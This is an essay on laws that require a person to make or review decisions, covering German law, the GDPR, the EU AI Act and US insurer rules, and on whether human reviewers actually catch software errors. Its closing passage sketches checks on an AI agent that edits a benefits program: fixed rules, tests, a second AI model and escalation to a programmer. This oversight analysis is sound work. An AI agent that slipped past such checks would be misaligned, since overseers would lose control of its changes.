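The law may require a person to make a decision even when everyone who needs to check it can do so. Germany, the European Union and several US states have such rules. Some people defend them because they fear that software will make mistakes, while others believe that certain decisions should come from a person even if software would get them right.

One can tell these reasons apart by considering a perfectly verified machine. Before each of its decisions takes effect, independent checkers confirm that the decision meets the stated standard and that no forbidden factor played a part. Fear of error is then no reason to keep the machine from deciding. If another reason still applies, the verification condition is not the only limit on what people should automate.

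| Rule | What it covers | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 35a, German Administrative Procedure Act | Official decisions in individual cases | Decide, unless a legal provision permits automation and leaves no discretion or margin of judgement |
| Article 22, GDPR | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decide, unless one of three exceptions applies |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Oversee the system while it is in use |
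| Insurance laws of California and Arizona | Refusals of treatment or payment on medical grounds | Judge the case before the insurer refuses |

### Discretion in German law

Since January 2017, Section 35a has let an authority issue an administrative act fully automatically if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An administrative act is a binding official decision in an individual case, such as a building permit. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to fine someone who parked illegally. An authority has a margin of judgement where the courts largely accept its view of whether a condition is met, as they do with examination grades.

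*§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically and again excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgement, all in one sentence. Guckelberger (2024) notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that most German states have adopted section 35a for their own authorities.

Even if automated decisions could be verified perfectly, a legal provision would still be needed to settle who may choose to automate. A parliament may not want an agency to make that choice alone, however good the software is. But once parliament has agreed, nobody has to review individual cases.

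The exclusion of discretion resembles the verification condition, since a decision with several lawful outcomes has no single right answer to check, but in practice the two rule out different decisions. German courts usually decide for themselves what an undefined term such as "hardship" means, and allow the authority a margin only in special fields. The wording of section 35a might therefore permit automating a scheme that had to pay Ruth $150 whenever she was in hardship, even though nobody could verify the result. Conversely, a town may have discretion over parking fines but follow a published tariff in every ordinary case. Section 35a excludes those fines from automation, although anyone could check them.

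Some German legal scholars would therefore let software decide even where the authority has some latitude, unless special circumstances might matter in the individual case. This is a better test than the wording of the statute, but it is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to notice the special circumstances, and software that looks only for the expected ones will miss the rest.

### Automatic tax assessments

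German tax and social law have their own rules, which, as Guckelberger explains, allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Unlike section 35a, these rules don't exclude discretionary decisions, so in Germany Ruth's claim would fall under a looser rule.

Tax offices had strong reasons to automate early. Kube (2021) notes in *Steuer 4.0* that tax law is largely numerical and that officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return. At 20 minutes each, a million returns would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 200 people.

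Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, software may issue the assessment itself. Under section 88(5), it may also filter the returns by risk and send the suspicious ones to officials. The law sets four minimum requirements for the filter:

- Officials must fully examine a sufficient number of returns chosen at random.
- They must examine the returns that the filter picks out.
- They must be able to pick out other returns themselves.
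- The tax authorities must regularly review whether the filter works.

The random checks let officials estimate how many errors the filter misses. Without them, officials would see only the cases it flagged.

Taxpayers can't do this test themselves. The authorities may keep the details of the filter secret if publishing them would endanger lawful and uniform taxation, since people who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. The checks also have a constitutional basis, because Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires taxes to burden people equally in practice as well as in law. If nobody examines what people declare, honest taxpayers pay more than dishonest ones.

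The filter and the random checks guard against error, so a perfectly verified machine would make them unnecessary. Under another provision of Section 155(4), an official has reason to handle a case if the taxpayer writes something in a field of the return meant for unusual circumstances. The taxpayer doesn't have to show that the software would have made a mistake.

### Credit scores and Article 22

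Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

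None of these exceptions depends on accuracy. Article 22 lets a lender use a mediocre model on someone who has consented, but prohibits even a perfectly verified one if no exception applies. Article 22 must therefore be meant to do more than prevent errors, and the right to put one's point of view suggests that it is also meant to let people be heard.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommended. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information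 and that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

The court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give someone a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. Had the court ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to answer OQ. The lender could say its staff made the decision, and it couldn't explain the score because it didn't know the formula. SCHUFA knew the formula but could say it hadn't made the decision.

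The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance on a score is too much. If staff approve only three of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, the score has evidently determined the outcome, but it probably hasn't if they approve 300. This count is an awkward test of human judgement, though, because staff have fewer good reasons to depart from a score as it gets better. A conscientious reviewer would agree with a perfectly verified machine every time, and an outside observer couldn't distinguish her work from rubber-stamping.

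Courts can instead look at what the reviewer did. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes the case of four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in most of these deactivations.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

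In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The dispute is mostly about the word "necessary" in the contract exception. Data protection authorities have read it strictly, so that automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well. A small lender with 30 applications a day would struggle to use the exception, because its staff could decide them. The Commission's explanatory text, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would let a company automate a decision even if a person could have made it too.

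EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal told Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, a company can justify automation by building a business that depends on it. The objection is serious because, under such a reading, the lender that dismissed its loan officers would have a better legal case than the one that kept them.

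The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have wavered on the Commission's change. Their first draft, in February 2026, would have deleted it, the German outlet netzpolitik reported in *Datenschutz-Reform*. EDRi welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus* as a step in the right direction. By June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) contained a compromise in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text. The recital restates the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions but keeps the statement that a company may automate a decision that a person could have taken.

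Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding by themselves. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours looser rules, argues that moving reforms into recitals gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform. Article 22 illustrates the problem, since a company and a regulator could each quote a different half of the June recital to support their own reading.

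At the end of June, a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a dozen changes without mentioning automated decisions, which suggests that the Council doesn't regard changing the rules on them as one of its main reforms. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has a position too. Until the negotiations end, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

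### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. It does not require a person to make the decisions. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

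High-risk systems include many that assess creditworthiness, job applications or eligibility for public benefits. A benefits agency could satisfy Article 14 with a few trained staff who watch the figures and can intervene, while most awards take effect without anyone judging them. If those awards were solely automated decisions under the GDPR, its Article 22 would still apply.

The AI Act does require a person in each case in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other bodily feature. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The law relies on these people to do the verification, and they would have nothing to do if others had already verified the machine.

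These duties are not yet in force. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the act lists in Annex III, such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU adopted an amendment in June 2026 that postponed them. The dates moved because standards, guidance and national authorities were late, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Clubic's *EDRi* confirms that the amendment has taken effect.

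Article 14's stated purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a machine were perfectly verified, most of that purpose would no longer apply. People would still need the power to stop the machine, because they may come to think that the standard it was verified against was wrong.

The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked for control in this broader sense on 30 November 2026, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, warns of AI that improves itself without human direction. His demand applies to verified machines too. But control of a system doesn't require a person in every decision. A tax authority can rewrite its program or switch it off without having an official read each return.

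### Refusing medical treatment

Two US states require a person to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that judgement, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a contractor or a program.

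Neither law stops software from approving a request. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests and a clinician takes 15 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours. If software approves 8,500 and clinicians review the other 1,500, they would need 375 hours.

The asymmetry makes sense here because an automated decision is dangerous when it takes effect against a clinician's judgement or without any. The treating doctor has already recommended the procedure, so an automatic refusal would overrule that judgement, while an automatic approval would follow it. In Utah's prescribing pilots, approval is the dangerous output, because a renewal may be approved without any clinician having considered it.

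Insurers also have a financial incentive to refuse treatment, since they save its cost while the patient bears most of the harm. The laws compensate by making refusals slower and more expensive than approvals, but they cover only refusals on medical grounds. Software may still reject a claim because the policy had lapsed, which anyone with the records can usually check.

These laws exist mainly because of concerns about error and incentives, and a perfectly verified machine would resolve both. Such a machine may never exist for decisions about medical necessity, because competent doctors disagree about what a patient needs. As long as they do, the laws in practice make a named professional back the refusal with her own judgement.

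### Someone to answer for the decision

Pope Leo XIV also emphasised responsibility as the reason for requiring a person when he addressed AI scientists on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

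The philosopher Andreas Matthias had stated the worry precisely in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine's actions if they can foresee and control them. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to do either, so if it harms someone, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

This argument depends on unforeseen harm, and a machine with verified outputs would cause very little of it. Even with ordinary software, the law can close much of the responsibility gap by making the organisation liable for whatever its system does. Involving people also doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for a mistake. Officials designed and defended Robodebt, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not make findings against two of them until 2026.

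The argument for requiring a person is stronger if it rests on people's ability to refuse, rather than on having someone to blame. If a government changed the rules to strip an unpopular minority of its benefits, a perfectly verified machine would cut off every member of that minority overnight, and each decision would be correct under the stated standard. Verification protects people only from decisions that depart from the standard, so it would not help when the standard itself is cruel. If a thousand officials had to carry out the change, some would resign, delay or tell a journalist.

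Relying on officials to refuse unjust orders is a weak safeguard, because many have carried out cruel orders and some have obstructed just ones. It still has some value where the state imprisons people or uses force against them, since the harm is grave and a court may intervene too late. This reasoning fits the pope's short list of decisions, but it is a much less convincing reason to have a person calculate a broadcasting fee.

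### A hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop people's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. A recipient had to be able to speak to the person deciding the case. The city had allowed written statements, but the court thought that many recipients could not write well enough to use them, and that people cannot adapt a written argument to the decision-maker's concerns as they emerge.

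Both points concern accuracy. Software can now ask Ruth about the heating arrears and follow up on her answer, possibly more thoroughly than an officer who has 20 files left that day. A perfectly verified machine would, by assumption, have obtained every fact that mattered.

There is still value in being heard by someone who can understand what the decision means. A woman who is about to lose her children may want to explain herself to a person who knows what that loss would be, even if nothing she says could change the outcome. Listening to her treats her as someone the state owes an explanation, and correct paperwork cannot replace that.

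This reason still applies when a decision can be verified, but it supports something narrower than a right to a human decision. Most people don't want to discuss their tax assessment with anyone. Those who want to discuss it need a person who will listen and has the power to act, but that person need not have made the first decision. Timing matters most, because a hearing three months after the rent money stopped would have been little use to the families in New York.

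### Mercy

Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow or require because of their situation. Section 227 of the German Fiscal Code, for example, lets the authorities waive a tax debt if collecting it would be inequitable in the individual case. Even when the assessment is automated and correct, an official may still decide not to collect the money.

A program can imitate part of the power to waive debts, for example by waiving every debt below €50 owed by someone over 80. But once the waiver is a rule, anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to it, and it doesn't help a man of 79 whose house has just burned down. Programmers can add rules for fires and floods, but there will always be circumstances that nobody listed, and the power to waive debts exists for those circumstances.

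This reason for requiring a person would hold even if verification were perfect, because checkers confirm that an output meets the stated standard, and a merciful decision sets that standard aside. A language model could also respond to a misfortune the standard doesn't list, perhaps quite sensibly. But nobody could verify its mercy any more than an official's, so under the version of the verification condition defended earlier, the decision stays with a person.

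When officials show mercy, they favour people who plead well or resemble them, and they treat similar cases differently. The unfairness is smaller if officials can depart from the rule only in the person's favour, because nobody is then treated worse than the rule prescribes. An auditor could also compare waivers by postcode or nationality to see whether officials mainly favoured people from their own area or country.

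### The case against a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the most thorough case against a general right to have a person decide in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq examines four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and harm to third parties. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and that people would usually be better served by a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" where prediction is technically suitable for the task.

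In the narrow statistical sense, a tool is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual ones. For example, about 20% of the defendants it gives a 20% risk of missing court do miss it. A right to calibration in this sense alone would be worth little. If 20% of all defendants miss court, a tool that gives every defendant a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but gives a judge no information about any particular defendant. Huq intends the right to address discrimination, privacy and due process too, so it has to include much more than matching rates.

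Huq's criticism is persuasive about the first decision, because people can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, studied asylum decisions in the United States and found that Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. All of these applicants had a hearing and a human decision, but for many of them the identity of the judge probably mattered more than anything they said.

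Such disparities are also harder to trace in a single case than bias in software. Researchers needed a large set of records to establish the pattern, and the pattern still doesn't show which refusals were wrong.

Consistent decisions can still be unfair. Software that copied the harsher judge would treat every Colombian applicant alike and grant 5% of their claims. The Miami figures count against relying on a person simply because she is a person, but they support using software only if somebody has tested it against a defensible standard.

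The criticism has less force against a right to reach a person after the machine has decided, or when it is about to refuse. That weaker right doesn't reduce accuracy if reviewers may change a result only for stated reasons that an auditor can examine. It also preserves a hearing and the possibility of an exception, the two things that verification can't supply.

The free-text field on the German tax return is a low-effort way of providing it. Ruth's form could have a box for anything the questions missed, and writing in it would send her claim to an officer before a refusal took effect. If one claimant in 20 used the box, officers would read 2,500 of the 50,000 claims. The agency would have to give them enough time to read each claim properly and the authority to overrule the software, because otherwise the box would only delay the refusal.

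## Whether human reviewers find the errors

An officer with Ruth's file, enough time and the authority to change the award may still miss the swapped digits. The officer may also change an award that was right. Adding this review improves the decisions only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

### When review adds errors

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer examines them all, corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions. She fixes 80 of the 200 errors but makes 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions wrong. That leaves 218 wrong decisions, 18 more than there would have been without the review.

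If e is the software's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and r the share of correct decisions she reverses, review reduces the number of errors only if

e > r / (c + r)

For this reviewer the threshold is 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2.4%.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
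| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

A better program can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one if her habits stay the same.

A higher catch rate doesn't help much if it comes from rejecting more of everything. The people who checked facts against whole articles about threatened animals caught 74% of the wrong answers but rejected 9% of the right ones, which helped overall because about 30% of the answers were wrong. If only 2% were wrong, reviewers with the same rates would catch 148 wrong decisions in 10,000 and reject 882 right ones. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer decisions once they noticed how rarely the software was wrong, but they would probably catch fewer errors too.

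The count also gives every error equal weight. If officers review only refusals, the only errors they can add are wrongful approvals. These do less harm than wrongful refusals, so the review can be worthwhile even if it adds more errors than it removes.

### Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that give people a role in overseeing algorithms. Green concludes that most research suggests people can't reliably perform that role.

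| What the policies do | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to escape the rule |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often overrule good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The power to overrule, explanations and training rarely make people better at finding errors |

In London, police officers judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges, by contrast, often override their tools and detain defendants whose risk scores supported release. Green counts these overrides as harmful, but the higher detention rate is weak evidence for that, since nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Judges were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score,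 which is more worrying. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of their tool's errors.

Green's second objection is that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is only useful if it can change some sentences, and judges then have to know when it is wrong.

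The reviewer also gets blamed for the system's errors. After a false match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Of 100 such matches, a reviewer who caught 40% of the errors would still leave about 58 wrong ones, which is a large improvement but still far too many.

Green's case is weaker for decisions whose answers can be checked. Green argues, among other things, that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. That may be true of predicting reoffending, where a reviewer has nothing to compare the prediction with, but it is false of checking a highlighted path through a maze, or Ruth's $140 once the payroll return is on the officer's screen. Much of the evidence comes from predictions about people, so it is less relevant to an officer comparing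 two numbers.

Green would keep human reviewers, but an agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments would start with laypeople in a laboratory and then test the staff who would do the reviewing. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system could be used, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring the reviewers after adopting the system.

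Like the verification condition, this puts the burden of proof on the agency, but the proof must cover the software and the reviewer together. If an agency's case for its software depends on officers catching the errors, it has to show that they do. The experiments should also include officers working without the software, because otherwise an agency might reject a flawed system even though its officers make worse decisions without it.

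### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine and look less hard for contrary evidence. Green distinguishes two kinds of error. In errors of omission, people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an officer never opens the payroll return because the software flagged nothing. In errors of commission, people follow the machine's advice against the evidence, as when an officer confirms a refusal despite having the letter about Ruth's heating arrears in front of her.

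Expertise doesn't prevent reviewers from being misled by a machine's wrong answer. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside each one. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. A reviewer who has seen the machine's answer tends to start from it, which makes her more likely to repeat its mistakes.

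Attention also fades when errors are rare. An officer who reviews 40 claims a day at a 2% error rate sees about four wrong awards a week. At 0.1%, she sees about one every five weeks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research in which experts grew less vigilant because automation was consistently right, and became more vigilant again when its reliability varied. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was watching a television show on her phone.

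Reviewers are more tempted to defer to software when they are short of time. Some content moderators get only seconds to judge a post that software has flagged. Even a careful officer can't compare a form, a payroll return and four letters in that time.

Employers may also discourage disagreement. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. The rules let advisers change the result, but advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. According to the EDPS, targets in Robodebt rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued rather than for getting them right.

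A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS summarises, suggests that reviewers may serve their employer's interests even without such orders. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from an AI without that design, and others saw none. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them. Telling reviewers that they may overrule a biased system is therefore not enough to ensure that they do.

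### The dispute over nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns who decided when an insurer would stop paying for elderly patients' nursing care. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public scheme for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to help review their care. The tool uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility and what they will need afterwards.

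The plaintiffs and UnitedHealth Group describe the reviewers' work very differently. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel, Asp and colleagues, set out their allegations in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). The company gives its account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

| Question | The plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth replies |
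|---|---|---|
| Who ends coverage? | In practice, the tool | Only physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool |
| What do care coordinators do with the estimate? | Follow it, or face discipline or dismissal | Plan the patient's discharge and help set the dates for reviewing the stay |
| How does the company assess coordinators? | By how closely they follow the tool | Their assessments are irrelevant, because they may approve care but not deny it |

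No court has found either account true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrode them. The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for later in the case. The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors, along with its internal AI board's documents on the tool, but not the source code. In September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

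The statistics in the case prove less than they seem to. The plaintiffs cite a Senate investigation in which UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth took over the reviews in July 2019, when UnitedHealth also began using nH Predict, so the rise could come from the new reviewers, the tool or both. The plaintiffs also say that over 80% of appeals against refusals to authorise care in advance succeeded. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 50 patients appeal and 40 win. If the appeals were decided correctly, anywhere from 4% to 99% of all the denials could be wrong. *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes an allegation that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate". If that figure comes from appeals, it doesn't establish the error rate across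 all denials either.

Even by UnitedHealth's account, the tool could affect who loses coverage. Coordinators use it when they schedule reviews, although the company says they set the dates by clinical judgement. If the tool predicts a stay of 14 days, a physician might assess the patient on day 14 rather than day 20. Coverage could then end sooner even if the physician applied Medicare's criteria conscientiously and never saw the estimate.

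Many stays could end on the predicted day either because the tool is accurate or because it influences the staff's decisions. A better test would give coordinators and physicians closed files in which a researcher had randomly lengthened or shortened the estimate. If their review dates or recommendations changed with the estimate, the tool was influencing them. The disciplinary records could then help show whether they felt free to disagree.

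### Measuring whether review works

The EDPS lists four things a reviewer needs: a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the job. Ghanem adds competence, time and a judgement formed before seeing the system's answer, and pairs each condition with something an auditor can measure. The proposal concerns software security, but most of it would work in a benefits office.

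| Condition | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted errors the officer catches without the software | Planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| Judgement before the answer | Share of cases in which she recorded her view first | She may record a careless guess |
| Enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available | A slow review can still be a poor one |
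| Attention | Share of planted errors caught, month by month | She may learn to recognise the plants |
| Power to overrule | Overrides compared with the software's error rate | Wrong overrides count too |

Ghanem rightly argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. But a plausible number of overrides doesn't prove that an operator is reviewing. The reviewer who caught 80 errors and introduced 98 new ones made 178 reversals, close to the 200 errors the software had made. An auditor who compared only those totals would think she was excellent, though more than half of her reversals were wrong.

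Planted errors, also called seeded errors, directly measure a reviewer's catch rate. The agency takes closed claims, swaps two digits in some and removes a household member from others, and mixes them with her normal work. It has to withdraw the altered claims before it pays any money on them. If she catches 40 of 100, her true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Planted errors also give her more practice at finding errors, which may keep her alert.

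The test also needs correct files, and many more of them than files with errors. If a reviewer wrongly reverses 10 of 1,000 correct files, her true rate of wrong reversals is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. If she also catches 40% of the errors made by software that is wrong 2% of the time, her review would reduce errors overall at the lower rate but increase them at the higher one. A test of 1,100 files would cost $22,000 at $20 each and still might not settle whether the review is worth having. But reviewing all 50,000 claims costs $1 million, so it makes little sense to economise on the test.

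Tests with planted errors can also overstate how well a reviewer catches the software's own errors, because she may find those more plausible. Ghanem proposes comparing the two miss rates. If a reviewer misses 30% of planted errors but 60% of the software's own, the ratio is 2, and the test has overstated her ability. A ratio of 1 would mean that the software's errors are no harder for her to catch than planted ones. This comparison takes a lot of work because, at a 2% error rate, a second team would have to recheck about 5,000 claims to find 100 of the software's own errors.

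To guard against anchoring, the officer can work out Ruth's award herself and write it down before she sees the software's figure. Ghanem cites an experiment in which such designs reduced overreliance. Working out the award first takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so an agency might require it for one claim in ten, chosen at random. If officers catch clearly more planted errors in those claims than in the rest, seeing the software's figure first is making them miss errors.

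### Reviewing fewer cases more carefully

Ghanem predicts that when there are many decisions, auditing a sample will catch errors more effectively than approving every case, but hasn't tested this. In a hypothetical example, an officer has 333 hours, enough for 10,000 reviews of two minutes or 1,000 reviews of 20 minutes. The quick reviews have the results already described, while the slow ones catch 90% of errors and reverse only 0.1% of correct decisions.

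The slow reviews cover 20 errors, fix 18 and add about one, which leaves the agency with 17 fewer wrong awards. The quick reviews fix 80 errors but leave the agency with 18 more wrong awards than before. The gain from the slow reviews is still small compared with the 200 errors in the full set. Sampling helps mainly if someone traces an error in the sample to its cause, such as a misread form, and the agency then corrects every claim with the same fault.

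The agency could also give a second officer only the cases the first one reversed, without saying which way she decided. Suppose the second officer confirms 90% of the 80 justified reversals and 10% of the 98 mistaken ones. This fixes 72 errors and adds about 10, leaving 138 errors instead of 218, with only 178 extra reviews. However, if officers need approval to reverse a decision but not to agree with it, they may stop reversing decisions. The agency should therefore also send the second officer some cases in which the first one agreed, and should never count reversals against her.

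### Testing a duty of effective oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to assess whether it is. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as training for the overseer, a warning about relying on the system too much, and a stop button. Or the auditor could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and overrule them correctly.

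A checklist is easy to use, but an officer who misses every error could pass each item on it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Testing people directly shows whether they find errors, but it takes time and expertise, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

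They suggest combining the checklist with experiments, which would be used where the checklist gives no clear answer. That is too lenient for an agency that decides 50,000 claims, because an ineffective review can still clearly pass the checklist. The checklist is better at showing that review is ineffective than at showing that it works. If officers can't change an award, or have 30 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read, the auditor can fail the arrangement without an experiment. The auditor should then test any arrangement the checklist doesn't rule out by planting errors, and pass it only if review leaves less harm than the software would cause alone.

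A lender with 30 applications a day couldn't afford this test, but its supplier could run one with staff from several small lenders and publish how often they caught errors and how often they wrongly reversed decisions. The lender would then only have to show that its own staff have similar training, time and authority to those tested.

An auditor can plant an error only if somebody knows the right answer, which makes hardship and fairness hard to test this way. If the rules don't define a wrong judgement of hardship, the auditor can instead remove all mention of the heating letter from the software's rationale and see whether the officer notices that the software ignored the letter. To test fairness, the auditor can give officers matched loan files with recommendations to refuse Samir and approve Simon, and compare how often they overrule each recommendation.

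## How far software can oversee decisions without people

If tests with planted errors show that human review adds little, an agency may want to leave case-by-case review entirely to automated checkers. Software development is a good place to study this, because a company can run a program thousands of times before releasing it and can usually restore the old version if something goes wrong.

Suppose parliament raises the income limit for a household of two from $1,800 to $1,850, and an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) updates the benefits program. Ruth's award should rise to 0.40 × (1,850 − 1,450) + 150 = $310. The agency could check the change in several ways before using it.

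| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The agent also edited the file of bank details | A wrong limit in a file the agent may edit |
| Tests | A test claim like Ruth's still gets $290 | An error in a type of household that no test includes |
| A second AI model | A clause of the new law that the agent overlooked | A clause that both models misread |
| Escalation to a programmer | Errors in the changes that the other checks flag | Errors in the changes that they accept |

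Ghanem divides such work among a builder that writes the code, a defender that reviews and monitors it, and a breaker that attacks it to find weaknesses. The same family of AI models increasingly plays all three roles.

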